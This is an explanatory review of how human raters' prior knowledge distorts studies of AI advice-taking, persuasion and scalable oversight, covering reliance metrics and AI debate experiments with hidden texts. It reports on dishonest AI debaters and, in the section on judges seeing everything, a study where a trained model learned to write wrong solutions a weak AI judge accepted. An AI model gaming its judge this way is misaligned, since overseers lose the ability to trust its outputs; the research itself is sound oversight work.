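# Controlling for what human raters already know in studies of AI trust and persuasion

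## How what raters already know gets into the results

In many studies of how people respond to artificial intelligence, a researcher asks people a question, shows them an AI system's answer or argument, and records what they conclude. Psychologists and computer scientists use this design to find out how far people rely on AI advice. Others use it to measure whether AI-written arguments change minds, and AI safety researchers use it to test scalable oversight, meaning methods that would let people supervise AI systems that know or can do more than they do. The people who judge the claim, answer or argument are the study's raters (researchers call them judges in experiments where two AIs debate). What raters already know affects the results of all three kinds of study, and the effect is often not visible in the published numbers.

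One question in an experiment on advice (Yaniv et al., 2012) was how many calories an orange has. A simpler version could ask whether it has more or fewer than 100. The correct answer for an orange of ordinary size is fewer. In a hypothetical study, 20 of 100 raters know this and the other 80 guess, half of them correctly, so 60 get it right without help. A second group of 100, with the same mix of people, sees an AI's answer, "fewer", before choosing. The 20 who know ignore it, and 64 of the other 80 choose "fewer", so 84 raters are right.

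A researcher studying trust would report that 84% of raters agreed with the AI, one studying persuasion would report that the AI's answer moved opinion by 24 percentage points, and one testing an oversight method would report that accuracy rose from 60% to 84% and might call the method a success. All these figures are correct, but they include 20 people on whom the AI had no effect. Among the 80 it could affect, the number who agreed with its answer rose from 40 to 64, a shift of 30 percentage points.

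If the AI instead wrongly answers "more" and persuades the same share of the raters who don't know the answer, the 20 who do know still say "fewer", and so do 16 of the others. A report could state that 36% of raters caught the AI's error, but 20 of those 36 people already knew the answer.

### What a rater can know or believe

Prior knowledge is whatever a rater knows about the question or its field before seeing any AI output. In the strict sense, an informed rater could answer the question correctly without the AI and without guessing. In a looser sense, an informed rater knows the field but not necessarily the answer. For example, a dietitian who has never looked up the calories in an orange would still find an AI's claim of 300 absurd. Oversight researchers hope people will test AI claims against other things they know, as the dietitian does, but a rater who remembers the number doesn't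 need to.

A rater's prior belief is the answer they lean towards beforehand and how confident they are in it. It can be wrong, and someone who feels sure that an orange has 150 calories may resist good advice as firmly as an informed rater resists bad advice. According to Yaniv et al., people who already hold an opinion generally give it more weight than other people's opinions, and so gain less accuracy from consulting others than they could. Overestimating one's own ability can have the same effect. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, gave 249 people logical reasoning problems with AI advice and found that those who overestimated their own performance relied on the AI less.

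Raters also differ in what they know about the adviser. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. People moved their estimates 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested it would be poor, 37% when the description was neutral and 48% when it suggested the advice would be good. Of the sample and task characteristics the meta-analysis examined, only this information about the adviser independently predicted how far people moved.

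Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, explain why this last kind of knowledge needs separate treatment. A person can misjudge how often the AI is right overall, or fail to tell which of its recommendations are good. Publishing the AI's accuracy on test cases might correct the first mistake, but it would do little for someone who knows the accuracy figure and still disagrees with the AI in the wrong cases.

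### How researchers measure reliance

Trust is an attitude, while reliance is the behaviour of following AI advice when making a decision. People can have one without the other. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, give the example of a customer who distrusts a bank adviser but still decides that following the advice is the best option available. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between how much participants said they relied on an AI and how often they followed its recommendation. Their reports thus accounted for about 18% of the variation in their behaviour, which suggests that a trust questionnaire is a poor substitute for observing decisions.

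For numerical questions the usual behavioural measure is the weight of advice, the share of the distance from initial judgment to advice that the final judgment covers:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

A rater first estimates that an orange has 120 calories, gets an estimate of 70 from the AI, and settles on 95. The rater has moved 25 of the 50 calories toward the AI's estimate, so the weight of advice is 0.5. Ignoring the advice gives 0 and adopting it fully gives 1. A few people move past the AI's estimate, and researchers commonly count them as 1, as *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* does.

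*In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* gives the typical mean in such experiments as about 0.3. It also cites a warning from the researchers Soll and Larrick that a mean can hide differences between people. Everyone might move 30% of the way toward the advice, or 30% of people might adopt it outright while 70% don't move at all. If those 70% didn't move because they knew the answer, the mean describes the composition of the sample more than anyone's attitude to advice. The formula is also undefined when the initial judgment equals the advice, because the denominator is zero. Informed raters who receive correct advice therefore drop out of the average, and they are included only when the advice is wrong.

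Questions with right and wrong answers need something else. Schemmer and colleagues ask each rater for an initial judgment, then show the advice, then ask for a final decision. They set aside every case in which the rater and the AI agreed from the start, since an unchanged answer could then mean reliance on either (*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) repeats the point). Two measures cover the disagreements that remain:

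- Relative AI reliance is the share of wrong initial answers that right advice corrects. A rater who is wrong on five questions where the AI is right, and switches on two of them, scores 0.4.
- Relative self-reliance is the share of right initial answers that the rater keeps against wrong advice. A rater who is right on four questions where the AI is wrong, and holds firm on three, scores 0.75.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) carries these measures over to advice from large language models.

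Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to sort 16 hotel reviews each into genuine and fake. The researchers chose the reviews so that the AI was right on exactly half. Participants who saw the AI's verdict without an explanation had scored 55.5% on their own, slightly better than chance. They kept 71.9% of their right answers when the AI's verdict wrongly contradicted them, which the researchers took as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But the same participants corrected only 29.6% of their wrong answers when the AI's verdict rightly contradicted them, so they kept about 70% of those too. They mostly stuck with their first answers, at about the same rate whether the advice was right or wrong, so they were hardly telling good advice from bad.

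In the other half of the sample, where the interface highlighted the words behind the AI's verdict, the figures were 69% and 61%, so there was a gap. The rise in corrected answers only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.05), and ratings of trust barely differed between the groups. A rater who keeps a right answer despite wrong advice may therefore have known it, or may just as easily have made a lucky guess and been reluctant to change it.

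### A team that beats the AI without checking it

A simple model shows how far prior knowledge alone can carry a result. Let a share *k* of raters know the answer and ignore the AI. The rest know nothing and copy whatever the AI says, and the AI is right on a share *a* of questions. Informed raters are always right. The copiers are right whenever the AI is. The accuracy of people and AI together is then

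*k* + (1 − *k*)*a*

and subtracting *a*, the AI's accuracy alone, leaves a gain of *k*(1 − *a*).

| Share of raters who know (*k*) | AI accuracy (*a*) | Accuracy together | Gain over the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 75% | 82.5% | 7.5 points |
| 0.3 | 95% | 96.5% | 1.5 points |
| 0.6 | 75% | 90% | 15 points |
| 0.6 | 95% | 98% | 3 points |

Nobody in this model has weighed an argument or examined a piece of advice, yet the outcome meets the standard of complementarity that much of the field has adopted. Complementarity means that people and an AI do better together than either does alone. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) describes it as a design standard that has drawn considerable attention since 2021. With *k* = 0.3 and two-option questions, the raters alone would score 65% (30 who know, plus half of the 70 who guess), the AI alone 75%, and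 the two together 82.5%. Schemmer and colleagues define appropriate reliance by complementarity, so under their definition these raters rely on the AI appropriately.

Relative self-reliance is affected in the same way. Of the 65 raters in a hundred whose initial answer is right, 30 know it and 35 guessed. When the AI wrongly contradicts them, the 30 keep their answer and the 35 switch, so relative self-reliance is 46%. With *k* = 0.6, 80 initial answers are right, 60 of them from knowledge, and the score is 75%. Recruiting better-informed raters would therefore raise the score by 29 points, even though both groups treat advice the same way.

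Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) prove in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that people who cannot tell an AI's right recommendations from its wrong ones will on average do no better than the AI, however many they accept. In their example, an AI is right 70% of the time on two-option decisions, and a person who accepts 70% of its recommendations at random is right 58% of the time. So if a group of people reliably beats the AI, some of them must be telling its right recommendations from its wrong ones.

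In the model, the informed raters do that by comparing the AI's answer with one they already have. Schoeffer and colleagues also propose a score for the quality of reliance, from 0 to 1, which compares the accuracy people reach with the best and worst accuracy possible at their rate of acceptance. With *k* = 0.3 and *a* = 0.75, the raters in the model accept 92.5% of recommendations and override 7.5%. Every override is correct, so the score is 1. The score measures how well people sorted the recommendations, but not how they did it. How they did it is crucial for scalable oversight, because raters who catch errors only on questions they could have answered themselves will catch none once the AI works on questions they couldn't.

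The formula *k*(1 − *a*) assumes that raters are as likely to know the answer to a question the AI gets wrong as to any other. If they aren't, the gain is the AI's error rate multiplied by the share of its errors on which raters know the answer. If people and AI find the same questions hard, and raters know the answer to only 10% of those the AI gets wrong, the gain at *a* = 0.75 is 2.5 points instead of 7.5. If the AI's errors are on questions people find easy, and raters know the answer to 60% of them, the gain is 15 points. Telling these cases apart requires knowing how raters do on the specific questions the AI gets wrong, not just their average score on a knowledge test.

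Real raters don't fit this model exactly. The people sorting hotel reviews, for example, knew little and seldom copied the AI. But under the model, a study could produce a gain of *k*(1 − *a*) even if its raters evaluated nothing, so a gain of that size is not enough to show that they did.

### Confounding, dilution and moderation

Prior knowledge is a confounder only when it affects the outcome and also differs between the groups that a researcher compares, which is often not true in these cases. Suppose older adults take less advice than younger ones on a general-knowledge quiz. They may be more stubborn, or they may know more of the answers. *Cognitive and Emotional Factors Influencing the Incorporation of Advice Into Decision Making* reports a study that avoided this problem by asking participants to estimate the number of coins in a jar. The researchers chose the task so that no age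 group would have an advantage, and a pilot study with 132 people aged 19 to 89 confirmed that none did. The same problem arises when researchers compare people who chose to use an AI with people who chose not to, or crowd workers in one study with doctors in another.

Random assignment deals with it. If a coin toss decides who sees the AI's argument, informed raters land in both groups in about equal proportion, and the difference between the groups is an unbiased estimate of the average effect. What informed raters do then is shrink that average. If the argument has no effect on them,

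average effect = (1 − *k*) × effect on everyone else

Raters who already know the answer dilute the measured effect. In the orange example, the 30-point shift became 24 points because 20% of raters knew the answer, and with 60% informed it would have been 12. The 12-point figure would be correct for that mixture of people but far too low for those who don't know the answer. Halving an effect roughly quadruples the number of raters a study needs to detect it, so researchers can easily mistake a diluted effect for no effect.

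A moderator is a characteristic of raters that changes the size of an effect. Dilution is an extreme case of moderation, but knowledge can also moderate an effect without cancelling it. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports that participants' ability at the task affected how their accuracy shifted, and analyses high-ability and low-ability participants separately. Knowledge could even reverse an effect. After reading a confident case for the 300-calorie orange, a dietitian may trust the source less than before, while a layperson may be convinced. Averaging their responses could make the argument appear to have no effect.

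When researchers assign raters at random to two oversight methods and compare the accuracy of their verdicts, what the raters already knew is the same in both groups, apart from chance. It mostly cancels out of the result, though it may still make the difference between the methods smaller. Randomisation doesn't solve the problem when researchers compare the raters' accuracy with that of the AI alone. The AI's score has no raters in it, so nothing cancels and all of *k*(1 − *a*) stays in the result. The same data can therefore show that one method beats another without showing that people have learned to correct the AI.

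### How often studies measure knowledge

Most experiments on reliance on AI collect little data that would help a reader tell how participants' prior knowledge affected the results. *For Those About to Rely* (Schaschek, Spatscheck and Winkelmann, 2024) classified 55 of these experiments by the human characteristics they took into account. Nineteen (35%) considered domain knowledge, and four (7%) considered AI literacy, which is closer to knowing how such systems work and fail. The review found neither in 35 of the experiments (64%).

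In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) examined 22 more recent studies, all of which measured reliance by behaviour. Twenty used lay people or crowd workers, and 45% set tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise. About half acknowledged this as a limitation. An earlier survey of more than 100 papers, *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021), also found that experts seldom take part, even though many of the tasks call for domain expertise, such as diagnosing disease or predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. Lai and colleagues attribute this to practical constraints and doubt that results from crowd workers would carry over to judges or doctors.

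Lay participants can also have prior knowledge. A crowd worker who knows nothing about cancer images may know a lot about hotels, films or oranges, and describing participants as "novices" in a methods section doesn't establish a value for *k*.

More encouragingly, 20 of the 22 studies in the newer review asked for an initial judgment before showing the advice. In the older and broader set that Schaschek and colleagues classified, 29 of 55 experiments gave advice only after participants had formed their own judgment. The newer studies may look better partly because Raees and Papangelis selected them for measures that usually need an initial judgment. Even so, initial judgments show what each rater would have said about each item without help, which a questionnaire about expertise could not. A correct initial judgment is still imperfect evidence of knowledge. In the two-option example with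 *k* = 0.3, fewer than half of the people whose initial answer was right knew the answer.

### Four views on what to do

Researchers have dealt with raters' prior knowledge in four ways. Some recruit raters who cannot know the answer, or invent the subject matter so that nobody can, as in the experiments on aliens' food preferences that Lai and colleagues list. Others accept any rater and record what raters believe before they see the AI's output, which gives a baseline for each person. A third group studies expertise itself, comparing people who have more of it with people who have less. A fourth group argues that a study should keep every rater and first define its estimand, the exact effect it aims to estimate in a stated group of people.

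People who hold these views disagree about the effect of dropping informed raters, which can sharpen an estimate or introduce a new bias. They also disagree about whether anyone can measure knowledge accurately, since raters sometimes guess correctly and asking for an initial judgment may change how they treat the advice that follows. It is also unsettled whether an argument that persuades people who know nothing about a subject will persuade those who know it well, and how much of the improvement in published oversight experiments came from what the raters already knew.

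## The case for using raters who cannot know the answer

A rater who can answer a question unaided can ignore the AI, so a study of such raters mostly measures what they already know. The simplest remedy is to ask questions that none of the raters can answer on their own. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) give this reason for the design of their experiments in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, where two AIs argue for opposite answers and a judge chooses between them. They write that a judge with the same knowledge as the debaters can work on the problem alone and disregard the debate. A judge who lacks that knowledge has to depend on what the debaters say.

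The simple model in the previous section supports using raters who cannot know the answer. If *k*, the share of raters who know the answer, is zero, then the gain *k*(1 − *a*) is also zero, and any improvement on the AI must come from evaluating its answers. The sample also has no raters who already know the answer and would dilute the measured effect.

Scalable oversight is meant for questions beyond the supervisor's knowledge, so researchers testing it have a further reason to choose raters who don't know the answer. This reason doesn't apply to every study of reliance. A study of how far doctors follow a diagnostic AI, for example, needs participants who know a lot of medicine.

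### Hiding the text

Most of the evidence comes from reading comprehension tasks. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used questions from QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts. It included only questions about science-fiction stories, which were nearly 28,000 characters long on average. The debaters could read the story, but the judge could not. Since the stories are fiction, general knowledge doesn't reveal what happens in them.

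The researchers chose questions that most readers got wrong with 45 seconds to look at the story, but that every reader got right with unlimited time. They kept two of the four possible answers, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one. The judge first gave a probability for each. Two debaters then argued in turns of up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotations that the judge could trust to be verbatim. After each round, the judge either gave a final probability or took a small points penalty to continue. Without the penalty, a judge could have continued until the debaters had revealed the whole story.

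The debaters in the main experiment were people, mostly from a university debating team. The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. They assigned the adviser the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who believed every consultant would score 50%. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies (p = 0.04), although the average debate revealed only 3.5% of the story. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers added consultancy about four months after they began collecting debates, and the participants changed over that time.

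When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate had no advantage. One reason was that GPT-4 was bad at lying. Judges were right 87% of the time when an AI consultant argued for the wrong answer, compared with 60% when a human consultant did.

Khan and colleagues got a clear result with AI debaters a few months later. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a second model chose the most persuasive. Debates ran for three rounds, and software marked each quotation that matched the story. In the main test, 21 people made 953 judgements on 47 questions. The researchers also ran the experiment with AI judges, and measured how well both the human and AI judges did without a transcript.

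| Experiment | Judges | Debate | Consultancy | No transcript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | People | 84% | 74% | Not measured |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 debaters | People | 78% | 80% | Not measured |
| Khan and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo debaters | People | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| Khan and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo debaters | AI | 76% | 54% | 48% |

Today's models are far more capable than these, so the percentages are out of date, but the design is still in use. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, hid the same kind of story so that the judge would need the transcript, and found that training the debaters to win raised an AI judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) also hides QuALITY texts, so that the judge must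 decide based only on the quality of the arguments.

### Why a hidden text still needs a baseline

Judges who haven't read a story can still score above 50% without help. Khan and colleagues tested this in a separate experiment, where people saw 24 questions with only the two possible answers to each. Across 480 judgements, they were right 60% of the time. Raters who knew a fifth of the answers and guessed the rest would get the same score, so the results look as if *k* were 0.2 even though the judges had almost certainly not read the stories.

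The wording of questions and answers probably gives raters some clue to the right answer. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi et al., 2022) includes a QuALITY question about an alien ship's main concern. The right answer is that the ship wants to deliver its passengers unharmed to its masters. The wrong answer is that it wants to deliver them unharmed to the bounty hunters hunting them. Someone who had never read the story might well prefer the first answer, because the second can be true only if bounty hunters are hunting the passengers.

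How much of the judges' accuracy can be attributed to the AI depends on the baseline. With a 50% baseline, debate improved human accuracy by 38 points and consultancy by 28. With a 60% baseline, the gains are 28 and 18. The 10-point difference between the two methods is the same with either baseline because whatever judges could guess beforehand helped them equally in both.

The 60% is uncertain. If the 480 judgements were independent, it would be more than four standard errors above chance. But each question received about 20 judgements, and people probably share the same hunches about a given question. If everyone answered each question alike, the sample would effectively be 24 questions, and 60% would be only one standard error above chance. The questions also differed from those in the main test, because having already judged a question would affect how a person judged it again. An unusually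 hard batch is unlikely to explain a gap of 28 points, though, because accuracy in Khan and colleagues' debates stayed between 86% and 92% across several batches of questions.

Michael and colleagues had no such baseline, but they did have the judges' opening probabilities. These were between 45% and 55% in 91% of debates, and the researchers concluded that judges can almost never guess the answer from prior knowledge. Khan and colleagues' result suggests that this conclusion is a little optimistic. Judges who start at 50% feel that they don't know the answer, but they can still guess correctly more than half the time.

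AI judges also need a baseline because the stories are in the public domain, and a model may have read them in training. The AI judges' 48% without a transcript gives no sign of that. A baseline is even more important when the hidden text describes the real world, because raters could have learned the same facts elsewhere. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, hid the articles for three sets of questions, and they note that the article may be unnecessary for one set, BoolQ.

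### Other ways to keep raters from knowing

Before any study hid the stories from judges, Parrish and colleagues limited judges to five minutes per decision, with the story available throughout. Judges always saw short extracts chosen to support each answer, and for some questions they also saw arguments and counter-arguments by professional writers. They chose correctly 74.8% of the time with the extracts alone and 72.2% with the arguments and counter-arguments as well, which was not a significant difference. The arguments also made no significant difference when the researchers gave judges more reason to abstain if unsure.

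On the same collection of questions, then, debate helped judges only when they could not consult the story. The two experiments differ in other ways, such as the debaters' experience and the judges' chance to ask questions, so the comparison doesn't prove that access to the text was responsible, but it is what Khan and colleagues' argument predicts. A time limit makes the answer harder to find, but not impossible, and it gives fast readers an advantage. Parrish and colleagues had also kept only the best 16 of 32 judges from a pilot, based on how well they did once they could see the story, so they had selected people who were good at answering without the arguments.

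Inventing the subject removes more. The alien food preferences mentioned earlier come from Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, who wanted to know what makes an AI's explanation hard to use. They told participants that a machine had worked out what aliens like to eat in various circumstances, and showed them its rules. One rule might recommend dairy or vegetables when it is raining and the alien is grumpy. Participants then checked whether a proposed meal obeyed the rules, for example. A dictionary listed which foods counted as dairy, so that everyone worked with the same concepts, and each question concerned a new alien, so that nothing learned from one would help with the next. A parallel version replaced meals with medicines that don't exist. (Some oversight researchers have used questions about constructed languages in a similar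 way.)

Such a design can isolate small differences between explanations. Lage and colleagues found that defining new concepts within an explanation slowed people by up to about 20 seconds, making the explanation longer slowed them by about 10, and repeating terms slowed them by no more than a few. People still differed in how well and how carefully they reasoned. The researchers recruited 900 participants but analysed data from only 367, mainly because the others had failed the practice questions.

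Inventing the task also removes any truth outside the AI's own rules, and a trust researcher might want to keep such a truth. A meal is right for an alien if it meets the rules, so participants can notice when a recommendation breaks the rules but not when the rules themselves are wrong.

Researchers can avoid this by using real questions and recruiting able people from outside the field. The best-known example is GPQA, a set of 448 science questions that Rein and colleagues released in 2023. Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote the questions, each with four possible answers, and skilled non-experts tried to answer them. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that the non-experts were right 34% of the time after spending more than 30 minutes on average with unrestricted access to the web. Guessing would give 25%, and people who knew 12% of the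 answers and guessed the rest would score 34%, so searching helped the non-experts very little.

These raters resemble the dietitian in the previous section. A physicist reading an argument about genetics, for example, may not know the answer but still knows how scientific arguments work. However, questions this hard are also hard to mark. GPQA's experts agreed with the official answer only 65% of the time, or 74% excluding questions on which they later admitted a mistake.

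A subset called GPQA Diamond contains 198 questions that both experts answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. It is a better test for non-expert raters, though a new group will probably score slightly higher than the first, because some of the first group's wrong answers were bad luck.

The last option is a pretest that excludes anyone who knows the answer or does too well on similar questions. It works with any subject and needs no special material, but it will exclude some people who merely guessed correctly. The experiments described here screened mostly to keep capable people. Parrish and colleagues kept the judges who performed best, Lage and colleagues kept those who passed the practice questions, and Khan and colleagues cut 30 judges to 21 based on how well they agreed with others and explained their decisions.

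### What happened when the judge could see everything

If hiding the text only makes an existing effect easier to see, debate should also help judges who have all the information, though perhaps by less. In an early test, Khan and colleagues tried debate on exam questions with nothing hidden, using GPT-4 as the debaters and the weaker Claude 2 as the judge. They found no improvement over letting the judge answer directly.

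Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested this much more widely, with AI judges only. They used nine sets of questions, including mathematics, logic and science, and made about five million calls to language models. Debate beat consultancy throughout. When the researchers hid an article from the judge, debate also beat having the judge answer alone, except with the weakest judge. With nothing hidden, GPT-3.5 did better with debate than alone (p = 0.037), Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no significant difference (p = 0.1), and the weakest judge and Gemini Pro 1.5 did worse, though Gemini Pro 1.5 was judging debates between copies of itself and had no stronger model to learn from. The researchers concluded that debate offered a small advantage or none.

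This may be because judges who could solve many of the problems themselves had little use for the debate, as Khan and colleagues would expect. Alternatively, debate may have looked good in the earlier experiments because it gave judges parts of a text they lacked. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that the advantage of debate weakens when the passage is visible, which suggests that some of it came from retrieving evidence rather than from better checking.

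Their own experiments help separate the two readings. A stronger AI proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a critic agreed or disagreed with it. A weaker AI judge, which could see the whole problem, then decided whether the solution was right. In three of the five pairs of models they tried, adding the critic improved the judge's verdicts by 7 to 16 points, on a score that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. It made no difference in the other two.

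The size of the gap in problem-solving didn't explain which pairs benefited. In one pair that benefited, the stronger model solved 74% of problems alone and the judge 65%. In one that didn't, the figures were 65% and 52%. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to check. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but they show that debate can have a visible effect even when researchers hide nothing, provided that one side is really better at the task.

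In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems and rewarded it whenever a weaker AI judge accepted its solution. The judge saw each problem and solution in full. Without a critic, the model gradually learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer, and the model's best accuracy on new problems was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one. The researchers had to limit the length of the critiques because, in early trials, the critic learned to win by writing longer critiques.

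AI judges are a convenient substitute for people, but they may differ a good deal from people in what they know and how they use it. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) have now reported a benefit for human judges by using topics that few people know about, without a hidden text.

### Gaps in information and gaps in ability

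The main objection to hidden texts is that the gap they create between judges and debaters disappears once the judges read the text. Every judge in Kenton, Siegel and colleagues' study, including the weakest, did best when it could read the article directly. A gap in ability remains even when judges and debaters have seen the same material. One of Elasky and colleagues' judges had each logic puzzle in front of it and could solve only one in eight.

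People supervising a very capable AI would face both gaps, but the second is harder. Critics of the experiments include the researchers who ran them. Khan and colleagues list as a limitation that their debaters differed from the judges only in access to information. Michael and colleagues say they addressed a limited notion of the expertise gap, and Arnesen and colleagues call the debaters' advantage artificial. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues argue that the gap should ideally come from differences in several abilities.

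A defender can reply that information gaps are also real. Michael and colleagues note that their debaters had to draw on a text much too long to fit into the debate, and that hard scientific questions also require more material than a debate can hold. Someone who asks an AI about a thousand medical papers could understand any one of them but will never read them all. Hiding a text also lets researchers use the best available model as the judge, as Khan and colleagues mention, whereas a study of ability gaps has to use a worse one. These are good reasons to run the experiments. The results are fair evidence about supervising an AI that has read more than its supervisor, but weak evidence about supervising one that reasons better, as the small effects in the 2024 tests without hidden text showed.

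A second problem is that these experiments measured, in large part, how well the debaters found decisive quotations. Judges could rely on every verified quotation, and 81% of Khan and colleagues' judges said in a survey that they mostly decided by the quotations. AI judges were less accurate when they saw only the arguments, and more accurate when they saw only the quotations, than when they saw both. In debates with human judges, the honest debater's poor choice of quotations contributed to two-thirds of the judges' mistakes.

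Many real disputes have no equivalent of verified quotations. Khan and colleagues accept that without them a dishonest debater could invent another version of the story, and the judge would have no way to tell. They reply that useful forms of debate will rely on evidence people can check, such as trusted sources, simulations or experimental data. That is plausible for a dispute over what a contract says but, as they also acknowledge, it works less well for knowledge that a model has absorbed in training and can't trace to any source.

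The objection to invented subjects is that they remove the intuitions people normally use to catch mistakes. A nurse who sees a dangerous dose may stop before working out what is wrong with it, but nobody has that reaction to an imaginary drug for aliens. Lage and colleagues agree that real tasks are the ultimate goal, and defend invented ones as a way to control the knowledge and assumptions people bring. They also found similar patterns for meals and medicines, but both were imaginary, so this is weak evidence about real prescriptions. Their design suits their question, which was what features of an explanation slow people down, but it would be much less suitable for testing whether people notice bad medical advice.

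Raters can apply more of their intuitions to questions about a story they cannot see, and those intuitions can mislead them. Michael and colleagues found that in 29% of the debates that judges got wrong, the dishonest debater had appealed to a false intuition.

Even so, the judges in that experiment nearly always began without a firm opinion, and Michael and colleagues say that they did not test how debate works on people with strong existing views. Raters who cannot know the answer usually have no prior belief about it either. Outside the laboratory, many people are sure of answers that are wrong. Results from judges who start at 50% can't show whether a debate would correct someone who starts out 90% confident in a wrong answer.

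## The case for recording each rater's belief before the AI speaks

People usually have some opinion on the subjects where AI advice matters. Someone who reads an AI's argument about vaccines or nuclear power probably already leans one way, and may feel certain. Researchers who accept this ask each rater for an answer before and after showing the AI's advice or argument, and study how the answer changes, rather than looking for raters without prior beliefs.

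Recording beliefs first allows a study to include people who are confident and wrong, whom the hidden-text experiments left out. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked people whether claims about COVID-19 were true, then had them judge a debate between two AIs on each claim. Judges who began with a wrong answer switched to the right one a third of the time when they had rated their confidence at 70 or more out of 100, and 61.5% of the time when they had rated it below 40.

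### A design from research on advice

Psychologists call this design the judge-adviser system, a name Sniezek and Buckley introduced in 1995. Bailey and colleagues describe it as the most common way to measure advice-taking. The weight-of-advice metric comes from this research.

Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, used the design to test whether better-informed people take less advice. Thirty students estimated the dates of 15 historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal. A computer then showed each question again with the student's own estimate and one drawn at random from 50 that other students had given earlier. A student who had guessed 1905 might see an adviser's estimate of 1830 (the canal opened in 1869). The student then gave a final estimate and earned a small bonus if its error was below average.

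Yaniv measured knowledge by the average error of the students' first estimates and split the students at the median. The better-informed half gave advice an average weight of 0.20, and the other half gave it 0.33. In the Suez example, a weight of 0.20 would move a student from 1905 to 1890, and a weight of 0.33 would move the student to about 1880. Both halves became more accurate, but they would have done better by giving the advice more weight, since the best weight in hindsight averaged 0.44.

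Yaniv's explanation is that people can recall the reasons for their own estimate but don't know the adviser's. Those who know more can recall more reasons, so they give their own estimate more weight. A second experiment, with 48 people, fits this account. As the advice got further from their own estimate, the better-informed half reduced its weight from 0.33 to 0.17, much as the dietitian would dismiss an estimate of 300 calories for an orange. The less-informed half gave near and far advice about the same weight (0.44 and 0.49). A third experiment, with artificial advice at fixed distances, found a smaller difference between the two halves, with only borderline statistical significance.

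The initial answers in these experiments serve as both a baseline and a test of knowledge, so raters don't need a separate test. However, splitting raters by one set of answers will put some lucky guessers in the better-informed half.

Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022), in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, applied the design to AI with more than 1,100 crowd workers. Participants did tasks such as identifying a city from a photograph or deciding whether an online comment was sarcastic. They answered on a slider before and after seeing advice. The advice was always the average answer of about 50 earlier participants, but the researchers told some people that it came from a human and others that it came from an AI.

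People changed their answers in 34% to 54.5% of cases, depending on the experiment. They did so more often when the advice was labeled as coming from the source most participants thought was better at the task, which was the AI for cities and humans for sarcasm. Among those who changed their answers, the label made little difference to how far they moved. Recording answers before and after the advice therefore let the researchers separate the decision to use advice from how much weight people gave it.

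### Ways of asking for a belief

The simplest way to record a rater's belief is as a choice. A rater says that an orange has fewer than 100 calories, sees the AI's answer, and chooses again. The researcher learns whether the rater switched, but not whether the AI made the rater more or less sure. *The Bad Thing About Good Advice* reports that when a good adviser largely agrees with people, their best estimate barely moves but their confidence rises significantly. A researcher who recorded only choices or best estimates would conclude that such advice had almost no influence.

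Asking for confidence as well captures some of that influence, but the ratings can be hard to interpret. In the debate experiments by Carro and colleagues, judges chose between two statements and rated their confidence from 0 (not at all confident) to 100 (extremely confident). A rating of 40 can't mean a 40% chance of being right, because anyone who believed that would have chosen the other statement. Such ratings are adequate for tracking how one person's confidence changes, but less so for checking whether people are as accurate as they think.

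A probability slider avoids the ambiguity because it runs from certainty in one answer to certainty in the other, so a single number records both the rater's choice and their confidence in it. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) asked people for the probability that a person in a photograph was over 21. Their slider had no preset position, since people might otherwise have stayed close to it.

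Raters may still move a slider carelessly, or exaggerate. An incentive-compatible score rewards them for reporting what they believe. Kovach and colleagues used one that sets the rater's chance of winning a $6 bonus. In the usual version, a rater who reports a probability *r* wins with a chance of 1 − (1 − *r*)² if the statement is true and 1 − *r*² if it is false. Someone who believes a statement is 70% likely to be true has a 79% chance of winning by reporting 70%, but only 75% by reporting 50% and 70% by reporting 100%. Because the report affects only the chance of the bonus and not its size, cautious people have no reason to report a probability closer to 50% than they believe.

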